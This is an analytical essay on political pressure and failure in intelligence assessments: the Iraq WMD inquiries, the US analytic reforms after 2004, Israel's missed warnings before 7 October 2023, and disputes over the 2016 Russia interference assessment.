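The commission blamed analysts for being so certain that Iraq had weapons and for never considering that it might have disarmed, but not for failing to conclude that it had. In twelve years the agencies had produced no paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons to escape sanctions. The senior intelligence officer for the region said it would have been very hard to publish the idea even as a red-team exercise. Yet several human sources had said before the war that the weapons were gone, and one said Iraq would never admit it because doing so would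 be suicide in the Middle East. Intelligence officers tended to dismiss such reports as disinformation.

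## Did political pressure shape the Iraq estimate? The inquiries of 2004 to 2016

Intelligence officers who dismissed reports that Iraq's weapons were gone may have sincerely believed that Iraq was lying, and may also have known that the White House did not want such reports. The official inquiries that questioned analysts concluded that the belief was sincere, and critics replied that the inquiries had asked the wrong question. The two sides rely on much the same documents and disagree about less than their tone suggests.

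### What each inquiry could ask

In July 2004, the Senate intelligence committee published its findings on the quality of the agencies' work. Analysts had told the committee under oath that political pressure did not affect their conclusions about weapons. The committee had also approved a second phase on how officials used the intelligence in public. The Republican majority let this phase stall, and in November 2005 Democrats shut down the Senate for two hours in protest. Prados recounts that work resumed only after the Democrats won control. The report on public statements appeared in June 2008 and concluded that officials' statements had some basis in CIA reporting but went beyond it. The Republican minority rejected that conclusion.

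In Britain, a committee led by Lord Butler, a retired head of the civil service, reviewed the intelligence on weapons of mass destruction and also reported in July 2004. It found no deliberate distortion, but it criticized the government's public dossier on Iraq for leaving out warnings about how little intelligence supported it.

The WMD Commission, often called Silberman-Robb after its two chairmen, reported in March 2005. President Bush had appointed it and ordered it to compare the agencies' pre-war intelligence with what searchers later found in Iraq. The commission wrote in an endnote to its *Case Study* that how leaders had used the intelligence was a separate issue and "not within our charter". Patricia Wald, a former federal appeals judge who sat on the commission, defended this limit in *Analysts and Policymakers* (2006). She argued that members who had accepted one task could not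 ethically behave like a "runaway jury". She also thought it unrealistic to expect any president to appoint a bipartisan panel to examine his top officials' credibility in an election year. That is probably true, but it also explains why the report did not satisfy critics.

The Iraq Inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, which reported in 2016, had the widest scope because it could examine Britain's whole decision to go to war. *The mother of all post-mortems* (Jervis, 2017), by a political scientist who had studied the American failure, highlights the inquiry's conclusion that Britain joined the invasion before diplomatic options had run out. It also notes the inquiry's evidence that Prime Minister Tony Blair sidelined his cabinet and overstated the intelligence. The inquiry did not find that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text of the dossier.

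### "No evidence of political pressure"

The WMD Commission reported "no evidence of political pressure" on the weapons assessments and said that analysts universally denied changing any judgment because of it. The commission also found no evidence of politicization under the wider definition used by the CIA's ombudsman for politicization, which covers "unprofessional manipulation of information and judgments" even when nobody has applied pressure or intended to distort them.

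Interviews cannot easily rule out unintentional distortion, and some of the commission's other evidence fits badly with the second finding. Some analysts sensed that their superiors would not welcome challenges to the accepted view of Iraq. At WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons analysis, working-level analysts described managers who rewarded judgments that Iraq had active programmes and discouraged other judgments. An Energy Department analyst said that nobody had pressed the department to agree that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme, but that the department "did not want to come out before the war" and say otherwise.

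The commission attributed this to conventional wisdom, poor management and a climate of impending war. Yet an agency that supports a conclusion partly because a war is coming has let policy influence its judgment, even if it also has some evidence. Wald drew on the Energy Department's behaviour to suggest that analysts should demand more proof for a finding that could start a war, just as courts demand more proof to imprison someone than to stop him in the street. The department had apparently let the prospect of war lower its standard of proof.

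An employee survey in April 2004 also complicates the finding. In it, 17% of WINPAC's analysts said that managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones. The figure was 23% across the CIA's whole analytical directorate, so the problem was not limited to Iraq. The commission added in an endnote that 7% of WINPAC's analysts had experienced or seen a judgment changed "to suit a customer's preference". Nothing ties these cases to Iraq, and several analysts may have had the same case in mind, but the figure is still surprising given the universal denial.

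The commission was right to distinguish heavy workloads from political pressure. The ombudsman thought the Iraq analysts had worked under more pressure to produce than any others in the CIA's history. One was so busy answering questions that he stopped going through his own incoming reports and relied on a junior colleague with no expertise in Iraqi weapons to choose which ones he should see. Such workloads could easily have lowered the quality of the analysis without biasing it toward a particular conclusion.

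Wald accepted the commission's finding but called its main definition of politicization "admittedly narrow" and granted that critics had made some valid points. She wrote that the analysts' denials might reflect the questions investigators asked or an inability to recognize their own motives. She also thought that pressure on an agency's leaders could reach analysts through the managers those leaders appointed, so that an analyst would experience it only as a boss's dislike of a draft.

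### The analysts who wanted to correct the record

In the summer and autumn of 2003, after the invasion, a WINPAC biological weapons analyst investigated Curveball's story in Iraq and concluded that Curveball was a fabricator. The analyst told the commission that when he presented his case, his office director "read [him] the riot act" and accused him of "making waves" and being "biased". His managers later asked him to leave WINPAC. A chemical weapons analyst who pressed for a reassessment of Iraq's chemical programme said that managers had told him to leave too.

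The biological weapons analyst had also gone to the ombudsman, in November 2003, to complain that the agency refused to change a judgment. The ombudsman considered only whether anyone had pressured analysts to change their analysis, so his inquiry was unlikely to help the analyst. He concluded that there had been no such pressure and referred the matter to the head of the analytical directorate, who met the WINPAC analysts and explained why they did not need to reassess anything.

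According to this analyst, senior managers worried about how a retreat would look to the CIA's leaders (the "Seventh Floor") and to the administration ("downtown"). The CIA's inspector general gave more ordinary reasons for the delay. Managers wanted to let the search in Iraq finish and to question Curveball directly, and their biological weapons analysts still disagreed. These were reasonable grounds for waiting in late 2003. But in March 2005, ten months after the agency withdrew Curveball's reports, WINPAC had still not published a new assessment of Iraq's biological weapons.

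All this came too late to influence the estimate. It suggests how WINPAC's managers might have treated a dissenter in 2002, but does not prove they did. Rovner's piece for FPRI describes a prewar case. French intelligence had recruited Naji Sabri, Iraq's foreign minister, who reported through intermediaries that Iraq had no mobile biological weapons factories. The chief of the CIA's European division tried for months to follow this up. Someone at headquarters refused one of his subordinates a meeting about it and told the officer, "It's time you learn it's not about intelligence anymore."

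Not every complaint of suppression held up. Two analysts at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center said that the officer in charge of the estimate had deliberately left out their lower figure for Iraq's chemical stockpile. The commission found that the center had not used several opportunities to record a dissent, including the main drafting meeting.

### Pillar and Rovner against Jervis

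Paul Pillar was the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, which put him in charge of coordinating the agencies' assessments of Iraq. After retiring, he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the administration had misused intelligence in public "to justify decisions already made", a line that The Nation quotes. Cirincione (2006), in *Pillar of Truth*, singles out another of his statements, that no policymaker asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war. (The White House had asked for a paper on Iraq's weapons in May 2002, but that one was for the public.)

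Pillar thought the Senate committee and the WMD Commission had done good work on everything except politicization. He said at a 2006 Council on Foreign Relations event, transcribed as *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, that on this question they had basically asked analysts, "were your arms twisted?" He was not surprised that the analysts said no.

Pillar's own account, like the invented example of the five reviewers, depends on many small changes. In *The Perils of Politicization*, he compares a judgment to a sliding lever that a slight influence can move, rather than a switch with two positions. The Iraq estimate combined dozens of judgments about ambiguous evidence, so analysts had many chances to shift it slightly, perhaps without noticing. Pillar thinks that knowing what leaders wanted "almost certainly" also discouraged the agencies from looking for other explanations of Saddam's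 behaviour.

Rovner (2012) makes the stronger claim that the flawed estimates resulted from "a complete collapse in intelligence-policy relations". He argues that policymakers tolerated doubts about Iraq's weapons until the summer of 2002, then pressed the agencies to join a consensus that they needed the public to support.

Jervis disagreed. In a published exchange with Powers, a writer on intelligence who had reviewed his book, Jervis said he "would very much like to blame Bush and Cheney" for the intelligence failure as well as for the war. But his research had led him to think that blaming them for the failure let the agencies off too easily and would encourage people to expect much better estimates whenever leaders left analysts alone. Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, another review of the book, reports one of his main arguments, that the agencies reacted with "uniform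 surprise" when no weapons turned up. People who had knowingly exaggerated should have been less surprised. This is a good argument against deliberate lying, but not against Pillar's claim, because an analyst who has unconsciously shaded a judgment will still believe it.

Pillar's position is also closer to the commission's than it first appears. The commission interviewed the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia in November 2004, when Pillar held that post. It quotes the officer, without naming him, on a "zeitgeist" of official concern about Iraqi weapons that surrounded the analysts. He also said he did not see how the analysts could have reached a different conclusion from the intelligence they had. At the 2006 event, Pillar said that without politicization he would not have expected "fundamental differences" in the weapons judgments, only differences in their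 wording, caveats and emphasis.

Those differences could still have mattered. If political influence mainly removed caveats, it added to the false certainty that troubled the commission more than the wrong answer did.

The two sides also disagree about where the influence began. Pillar pointed out, as the commission had found, that drafts that suited the administration passed internal review more easily than others. The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence?* replied that this showed pressure inside the agencies, not from the White House. In Pillar's view, managers wanted to avoid the unpleasantness of giving policymakers something they would dislike. If so, the managers biased the review because of how they expected policymakers to react.

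### When the judgments hardened

If pressure produced the estimate, the agencies should have become more certain around the time leaders committed to confronting Iraq, which Rovner places in the summer of 2002. The commission and Wald quote enough earlier assessments to check this.

| Subject | First assessments | Late 2001 | October 2002 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | December 2000: one source suggests production, but "we cannot confirm" it | October: Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents | High confidence that Iraq has them |
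| Aluminium tubes | June 2001: CIA thinks them "more consistent" with centrifuges but is considering other uses | December: CIA believes they are for centrifuges | Most agencies see "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme |
| Chemical weapons | 10 to 100 tons | 10 to 100 tons | 100 to 500 tons, with production restarted |

Most of the change on biological weapons and the tubes had therefore happened by the end of 2001. Curveball's reports, which were false but new, can explain the change on biological weapons without White House pressure. This favours Jervis and the commission. It does not entirely rule out political influence, since the Bush administration took office in January 2001 and the September 11 attacks made threats look more urgent. Pillar has noted that the agencies' general statement on worldwide threats for 2001 did not mention Iraqi stockpiles. But Rovner's explanation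 requires the main shift to have come later.

Rovner's explanation fits the chemical estimate better. He says the upper figure of 500 tons came from the size of Iraq's stockpile before the Gulf War, not from new information. But in the spring of 2002 analysts had seen what they took for chemical weapons trucks, so they had their own reason to think production had resumed.

The clearest late change was in the public version of the estimate. According to Wald, it omitted 15 of the 40 caveats in the secret text. Prados found a memorandum in which the Pentagon's policy office listed the information it wanted from the agencies to strengthen the case for war. He says the changes between the July draft of the public paper and the final version closely followed the office's comments. The attempt to match the public paper to the secret estimate could explain a missing "we assess", but it explains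 new accusations less convincingly.

### Britain and other countries

Other major intelligence services also thought that Iraq had these weapons, and the commission took this as a reason not to blame analysts for suspecting it. Jervis finds the parallel with Britain striking, since the two countries' agencies made very similar mistakes about weapons. Both also correctly judged that Saddam had minimal ties to terrorists and that Iraq would be very hard to govern without him. These unwelcome judgments did not affect the leaders' decisions in either country.

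But we cannot learn from the British case what analysts would have written without pressure, because Blair had also committed himself to confronting Iraq. Rovner quotes a member of Blair's communications staff who proposed issuing the dossier in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the body responsible for Britain's intelligence assessments, because this would be "more interesting to the media". Blair told Parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed, and authoritative". Some of it was remarkably poor. Jervis cites a source in the Chilcot report who described glass spheres filled with poison gas. MI6, the foreign intelligence service, noted that the spheres closely resembled a weapon in the Hollywood film *The Rock*, but still found him credible.

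Critics of the war often cite a British document from July 2002 known as the Downing Street memorandum. It records the head of MI6 reporting, after talks in Washington, that the Bush administration was planning a war to remove Saddam and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed" around this policy. Wald points out that the memorandum gives no details of who said what to whom. It is good evidence that a well-placed ally thought the decision had come before the intelligence, but it does not identify any judgment that an American analyst changed.

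Countries whose leaders opposed the war, such as France and Germany, would make a better comparison. Even so, their intelligence services had exchanged reports with the Americans, and Curveball's story came from Germany. The comparison would also have to account for how certain those services were, because suspecting that Iraq still had some old weapons is a much weaker judgment than having high confidence in an active and growing programme.

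### The pressure over al-Qaeda

The administration also wanted evidence that Iraq was working with al-Qaeda, and it pressed for this much more openly. Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, said he had never seen such "hammering" in his 32 years there. Wald quotes a newspaper column about an alleged meeting in Prague between Iraqi intelligence officers and Mohamed Atta, one of the September 11 hijackers. CIA officers measured ears and noses in surveillance photographs to show that the report was wrong, but aides to Vice President Dick Cheney kept telling them to check again. John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, reportedly ended one heated conversation with "I'm not going back to the well on this."

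One CIA paper, written by the agency's Counterterrorist Center in June 2002, did move some way towards the administration's view. The paper described its approach as "purposefully aggressive in seeking to draw connections" between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The CIA's regional analysts, whom the center had not consulted, complained to the ombudsman. He blamed strained relations between the two offices and found that political pressure had not changed anyone's judgment. The intelligence agencies never described the relationship between Iraq and al-Qaeda as close to an alliance. Pillar called the whole subject "a manufactured issue", which officials kept alive by quoting scraps of raw intelligence.

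Jervis considered this strong evidence for his view. He argued that if politicization explained the agencies' assessments, those assessments would have converged with the administration's preferences, but on Iraq and terrorism "they never did". The political scientist Daniel Nexon disputed this in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012). He wrote that officials choose their fights and are more likely to threaten to resign over one they expect to win. Pillar adds that the fights over al-Qaeda left intelligence officers less willing to have another over weapons, where nearly everyone already shared the administration's belief.

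The al-Qaeda dispute rules out the crudest charge, that the CIA simply told the president whatever he wanted to hear. It also shows that senior officials were willing to pressure the agency. On weapons, though, the analysts believed what the leaders wanted them to conclude. They had much less to resist, so the lack of open conflict doesn't show much about whether they were influenced.

### What is still undecided

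Jervis and Rovner come closest to agreeing about the last months before the war. UN inspectors were back in Iraq and finding nothing, yet neither the American nor the British agencies seriously reconsidered their estimates. Rovner argues that this was because they had published their conclusions, so a revision would have meant admitting error in public. Jervis concluded that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers knew the war would happen whatever they wrote, and "essentially stopped doing serious and unbiased work". He thought the same might be true of the British but warned that plausible explanations are not always correct. On either account, a political commitment helped keep a mistaken estimate in place, even if it did not create the mistake.

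Nobody has shown how much more cautious the October 2002 estimate would have been under a president who did not want a war. Pillar concedes that very few cases of politicization can be proved, because nobody can observe what an agency would have written in a different political climate. Drafts of the estimate, with a record of who softened or hardened each sentence and why, would help answer the question.

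It is also uncertain whether a more cautious estimate would have changed the outcome. The campaign for war was already under way when analysts wrote the estimate. According to Pillar, only six senators and a handful of representatives looked at the secret text before Congress voted, and neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, read all of it at the time.

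## Reforms after 2004 and Israel's second surprise in October 2023

Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* in December of that year, three months before the WMD Commission reported on whether political pressure had shaped the Iraq estimate. The Act dealt mainly with the failures before September 11 but also addressed slanted analysis. By then, Israel had used some of the same remedies for decades, including a permanent devil's advocate, but they did not prevent a second surprise on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel.

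### New rules for American analysts

Until 2004, the head of the CIA was also the nominal head of all the US intelligence agencies. The act gave the second job to a new official, the Director of National Intelligence, who also became the president's principal intelligence adviser. Congress specified that the director could not be located within the Executive Office of the President. In *Senate Report 108-359* (2004), the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs wanted "an integrated enterprise" to replace a structure left over from the Cold War. A director above the separate agencies could in principle have insisted on a single procedure for reporting suspects like Mihdhar and Hazmi.

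Congress also wanted agencies to share more information. It later asked for a study of an "authorized use" standard, which would base access on a person's mission or the threat. Officials holding a secret would then rely less on guessing whether someone else needed it.

To improve analysis, the act required the director to ensure that agencies did red-team analysis where appropriate. The director also had to put someone in charge of checking that finished intelligence was objective. That person could not take part in writing the assessments. They had to review samples of them regularly and survey intelligence staff about objectivity every year.

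The director's office turned these duties into written standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015. The current version, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ODNI's *Analytic Standards*), applies to every US intelligence agency. Many of its requirements correspond closely to faults in the Iraq estimate.

| What analysts must do | What went wrong on Iraq |
|---|---|
| Describe how good their sources are, including access and motives | The estimate called Curveball "credible" without mentioning the doubts about him |
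| Separate evidence from assumptions, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong | Analysts built a larger chemical stockpile on a guess about tanker trucks |
| Assess plausible alternatives | No paper asked whether Saddam had disarmed |
| Explain changes from earlier judgments | Estimates of Iraq's weapons hardened over two years |
| Bring significant disagreements to readers' attention | A dissent on African uranium was on page 84 |

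The directive also assigns probability ranges to terms such as "likely", which means a 55% to 80% chance, and "very likely", which means 80% to 95%. Analysts may not state a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers can easily confuse the chance of an event with the strength of the evidence.

These rules would have made the estimate's weaknesses easier to see. But a manager who was sure that Iraq had weapons could have met the requirement for alternatives with a paragraph dismissing them. Compliance is also hard to measure. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, an editorial introducing a set of research papers, summarizes a study by Marcoci and colleagues on how people apply the standards to intelligence products. Single raters were unreliable, and a dependable score required at least three.

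At first, only analysts in the director's own office could use the act's ombudsman. Under the directive, analysts elsewhere can too, but must first exhaust their own agency's procedures unless they think those would not keep the complaint confidential. The ombudsman can look into a "lack of objectivity" as well as direct pressure. This broader test could have helped the CIA analyst who complained about Curveball in 2003, because the agency's ombudsman had applied a narrower one. The new ombudsman holds no other post in the director's office but reports to one of the director's deputies, and the president can dismiss the director.

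### What wider sharing cost

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a 22-year-old army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 250,000 State Department cables and hundreds of thousands of military field reports. She gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. The State Department had put the cables on a secret military network so that other agencies could use them. Manning had little need for most of them in her work, but she could open them without giving a reason.

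The department disconnected its cable database from the network that November. The following year, President Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set up programmes to detect insider threats. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, used his wide access as a systems administrator to take a large collection of the agency's documents. The NSA then began requiring two people for some administrators' work. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer networks for an Air National Guard intelligence unit. He had posted classified reports, many about the war in Ukraine, in an online chat group. The Pentagon then cut back its distribution lists.

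None of this justifies having kept Mihdhar's visa from the FBI. Sending one cable to the office that needs it is much less risky than letting everyone with a clearance search an archive. But before September 11, nobody knew which office would need which cable, and a searchable archive is one of the few ways to solve that problem. Monitoring searches is a reasonable compromise, though an analyst who knows that security officers investigate unusual searches may stop searching outside her own subject.

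### Do the analytic methods work?

Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step procedures for testing a judgment, such as listing rival hypotheses and checking each piece of evidence against all of them. A study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that intelligence reports using them covered a broader range of possible outcomes than other reports. This helps if analysts have been thinking too narrowly, but listing more outcomes does not make the main judgment more accurate.

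Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, complain that agencies adopted their preferred methods because respected insiders vouched for them, and never properly tested them. They suggest that some of the methods may even make analysis worse. The same year, Mandel and two other colleagues published an experiment with 50 intelligence analysts, half of whom had just learned a technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate than those of the untrained group. Simple arithmetic helped accuracy far more than the training did. Correcting the estimates so that they added up to 100%, and then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%. This was one short exercise, so it can't show how a technique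 performs over months of real work.

Assigned dissent also has a weak record in laboratory experiments. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues compared groups containing someone who genuinely disagreed with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Genuine dissenters prompted more and better ideas than any of the three versions of the role they tested. One likely reason is that people easily discount an argument when they know it is someone's job to make it. But an agency cannot order someone to disagree sincerely, so a devil's advocate may still be better than nobody arguing the other side.

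Evidence on routine forecasting is more encouraging. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts that analysts had made in their normal work, taken from memoranda written for the Canadian government. In one example given by Policy Options, analysts thought it "very unlikely", or 1 in 10, that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The forecasts were very well calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time. Analysts were also very good at discrimination, which means giving higher chances to events that happened than to events that did not. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

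Mandel and Barnes followed up in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017) with 3,622 forecasts, of which they could convert 2,013 into numbers. The analysts again did very well, and their main fault was underconfidence, the opposite of the error on Iraq. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, welcomed the first study but warned against "apple-orange comparisons" with earlier research in which experts had done badly, since the Canadian analysts may have done better because their questions were easier. According to Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, most agencies do not track their own accuracy, so few could run such a comparison.

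Forecasts can also be accurate on average and still miss the one event that matters. The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so 0 is perfect. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 5% every week for 100 weeks, and one attack comes. The score is (99 × 0.05² + 0.95²) / 100, or about 0.012. A second analyst makes the same forecasts, except that she raises the chance to 50% for three of the weeks, including the week of the attack. Her score is about 0.010. The two scores are almost identical, but only the second analyst gave the government a reason to call up its reserves.

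### The plan Israel had, and the people who believed it

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters broke through the barrier around Gaza in at least 60 places. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages, according to *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025).

Israeli Military Intelligence obtained Hamas's attack plan, known as Jericho Wall, in 2022. The plan described Israeli positions and communications hubs near the border. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures* summarizes the army's investigations, released in February 2025, which found that Hamas had been working since 2016 on ways to break the Gaza Division, the force guarding the border, and that Israeli officers had dismissed the plan as unrealistic. DW adds that Hamas considered carrying it out as early as May 2021, before Military Intelligence knew the plan existed.

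The plan did not circulate widely. Herzi Halevi, the army's chief of staff in October 2023, first heard of it two weeks into the war, according to Ynetnews. He had been deputy chief of staff when Military Intelligence obtained it. Whether Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had heard of it is still disputed. Jones and Pinfold found no evidence that political leaders had. But in October 2026, the journalists Ronen Bergman and Yuval Robovitz reported in Ynet that the plan had been passed to Netanyahu, contradicting a 55-page account of the failure that he had published.

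A sergeant in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, compared the plan with intercepted reports of Hamas training and concluded that Hamas was rehearsing it. Hanauer and Connell (2024) identify the sergeant only as "V" in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for an American defence research institute. Shortly before the attack, V wrote to senior intelligence officers, "It is no longer a plan only on paper." A lieutenant colonel had answered V's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me", and one officer wanted to separate what Hamas did for "posing" from what was realistic.

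Soldiers who watched the border on surveillance screens, most of them young women, reported people with maps examining the ground near the fence. At first they saw this once or twice a week, and later almost constantly. Superiors told one soldier that the people were farmers. A commander threatened another with a court-martial if she kept talking about "nonsense". Jones and Pinfold think bias against women and junior ranks may have played a part, but they caution against overstating it, since senior officers had also dismissed the plan.

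### The devil's advocate was right

The review department that Military Intelligence set up after 1973 had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists by 2023. Its head nevertheless disputed the accepted view that Hamas wanted quiet. He warned senior officials in writing on 21 and 26 September that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, and repeated the argument in a speech on the 26th. On the 27th he presented it to the head of Military Intelligence.

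He later said he had imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", so he apparently did not foresee an invasion on this scale. It is also hard to judge how much weight his readers should have given the warning without knowing how often the department had raised other alarms, because an office that exists to disagree will sometimes be right by luck. But a modest response, such as asking for a fresh look at Jericho Wall, would have taken little effort.

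Hanauer and Connell doubt that a bigger staff would have persuaded anyone. The first request they could find from a senior officer for a sceptical review of the intelligence on Gaza came from Halevi, in the early hours of 7 October. By then, dozens of Hamas members had switched on Israeli SIM cards, and officers were discussing by telephone whether the activity was a drill.

### Why the warnings changed nothing

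Israeli leaders believed that Hamas could not launch a large ground attack and would not risk the money Gazans earned from jobs in Israel. After an 11-day war in May 2021, the army also thought it had deterred Hamas. NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) reports that the army, in its later investigation, called this part of a "fundamental misunderstanding" that went back decades. Hamas encouraged the mistake. The army found that it "systematically employed deception tactics", according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a 'campaign between wars,' Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025).

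An officer who thought Hamas would train just as much for show as for war had no reason to change his mind, however many reports about training he read. V's comparison made the reports evidence of intent, because drills that matched specific steps in a captured plan were more likely if Hamas meant to use it. But nobody had ordered analysts to list the signs that Hamas was putting Jericho Wall into effect and watch for them, so officers could explain away each report separately.

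Israel had also moved intelligence staff from Hamas's ground forces to its rockets after Hamas fired 4,300 of them in the 2021 war, leaving only three people in the Gaza Division to study the ground forces. That same year, the army closed the unit that monitored Arabic-language social media. Retired Major General Roni Numa, who leads a later army inquiry into Jericho Wall, has criticized the reliance on technology over knowledge of language and culture, according to Arutz Sheva's *How the Intelligence Failure Was Born* (2026). Milshtein, a former head of Military Intelligence's Palestinian department, makes the same criticism in *50 years and one day* (2026).

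The Agranat Commission had hoped that rival agencies would correct Military Intelligence's errors, but they did little of this on Gaza. Hanauer and Connell write that neither the Mossad nor the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, offered much analysis of the threat. Bergman and Robovitz report that the Mossad had nonetheless judged that Hamas was not deterred. If so, Israel had a second opinion as well as a devil's advocate, but its leaders did not act on either.

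Jones and Pinfold put more of the blame on politics. They argue that Netanyahu preferred to contain Hamas and let it govern Gaza, partly because this kept the Palestinians divided, and that intelligence officers worked within those priorities. Netanyahu denies having had such a strategy. If analysts played down the danger because they knew what he wanted, that would be subtle politicization, but there is little evidence that they did. Halevi said in 2019 that Hamas was moving towards "an arrangement and calm", and politicians from rival parties agreed. In 2023 the head of the Shin Bet and Military Intelligence's research chief also gave Netanyahu general warnings of war, which suggests that officials were willing to tell him unwelcome things. His defenders point out that the Shin Bet warning did not mention Gaza.

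The reforms after the 1973 war gave people the right to object but did not require anyone to respond. A general could hear the devil's advocate, disagree, and leave the troops where they were without writing down why he thought the warning was wrong or what would change his mind. The Center for Israel Education lists a lack of critical internal review among the army's findings, although the army had a department for that purpose.

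### Three years without a state inquiry

The army has published only part of its investigation. The Shin Bet released a summary of its investigation in March 2025 and admitted that it could have prevented the attack if it had acted differently. It also blamed the policy of buying quiet, which had let Hamas build up its forces. Both organizations were judging themselves, and neither could question the prime minister under oath. Numa's inquiry was still under way in July 2026.

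Netanyahu said in October 2023 that everyone, "including me", would have to give answers, but only after the war. Three years later, he was the only senior leader from that time who had not endorsed a state commission of inquiry, according to *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (Yonatan, 2026). Under Israeli law, the government decides whether to set up such a commission, but the president of the Supreme Court chooses its members. Netanyahu wanted the governing parties and the opposition to choose them instead.

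On 25 November 2026, Israel's new parliament voted 65 to 50 to give initial approval to a bill creating an independent commission of inquiry into the October 2023 attack. The centrist Gadi Eisenkot had promised an independent inquiry in the preceding election. The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) reports that the bill must pass three more readings. The commission would have five members and a year to produce an interim report, whereas the Agranat Commission published its interim report less than six months after the 1973 attack.

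## Dismissals and disputed assessments in US intelligence, 2016 to 2026

The 2004 reforms gave American analysts written standards and an ombudsman, but their leaders could still dismiss them. In 2025 President Donald Trump's second administration removed the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the heads of the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies. Both organizations had contradicted the president. The administration says it is ridding the agencies of politicization, and its main example is an assessment from the end of 2016.

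### The assessment of Russian interference

On 6 December 2016, President Obama asked the intelligence agencies for an account of what Russia had done to influence the election Trump had just won. They finished the secret version on 30 December and published a shorter one in January 2017. They judged that the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, wanted to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Hillary Clinton, Trump's opponent. They also judged that he had "aspired" to help Trump win. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in this judgment, and the NSA had moderate confidence.

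In May 2025 John Ratcliffe, Trump's CIA director, told the agency's analysts to examine how their predecessors had produced the assessment. The resulting *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) describes a process even more rushed than the Iraq estimate. The main authors had less than a week to write a draft and less than two days to agree on it with other agencies. Most participants first saw the draft and the most sensitive intelligence at or just before the only in-person meeting, on 19 December.

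Compartmentalization made this worse. The judgment that Putin wanted Trump to win relied mainly on one secret CIA report. The agency had collected the information in July, but its director, John Brennan, restricted it so tightly that the CIA did not circulate it as a formal report until the week of the meeting. Some managers and analysts could see only parts of the draft, out of context. Yet more than 200 officials later received the finished secret version, so it is hard to explain why so few analysts could see the evidence beforehand. The agency heads also left out the DIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau, whose dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme had been closest to the truth.

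The secret report contained an ambiguous clause that, according to a senior CIA officer, "five people read [...] five ways". The reviewers checked the raw intelligence and found that the assessment's reading fitted it best. But they thought one report could not justify high confidence, and that the NSA's moderate confidence was right. They also found that the assessment omitted credible reports suggesting Putin cared less about who won.

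The clearest intervention by superiors concerned the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified allegations about Trump and Russia. FBI leaders said they would take part only if the assessment included it. The authors objected, as did the two heads of the CIA centre responsible for Russia. The agency's chief of analysis warned Brennan that including it would endanger "the credibility of the entire paper". Brennan overruled them. The agency heads put a summary of the dossier in an annex and said there that the analysts had not used the dossier to reach their conclusions. But the main text cited the annex to support the claim that Putin wanted Trump to win.

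One business day before the meeting, Brennan had also told CIA staff that the agency heads had a "strong consensus" about Russia's intent. The drafters consistently denied that anyone had pressed them to reach a particular conclusion. The Iraq inquiries had shown that such denials are weak evidence about subtle pressure. But the drafters had included the disputed judgment in their own first draft, and when the NSA objected at the meeting, they separated it from the better-supported findings.

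### Endorsements and accusations

In 2020 the Republican-led Senate intelligence committee endorsed the assessment and reported that analysts had faced no political pressure to reach specific conclusions. Ratcliffe's reviewers also called the assessment "defensible" overall and praised much of its sourcing. Ratcliffe had reason to want a harsher verdict, so this part of their report is especially credible. For the same reason, their criticisms should be read with more caution, although several rest on emails written at the time. The CIA had not done such a review earlier because officials considered it too politically sensitive.

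When Ratcliffe released the review in July 2025, he wrote that Obama's officials had "manipulated intelligence and silenced career professionals". The Japan Times pointed out that he did not mention the reviewers' support for the overall assessment. Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's Director of National Intelligence, went further and called the assessment "manufactured" in a statement from her office (ODNI, 2025). She cited an email in which her predecessor James Clapper, replying to the NSA's director, called the work a "team sport". Clapper could have been telling the NSA to fall into line or just asking several agencies to cooperate.

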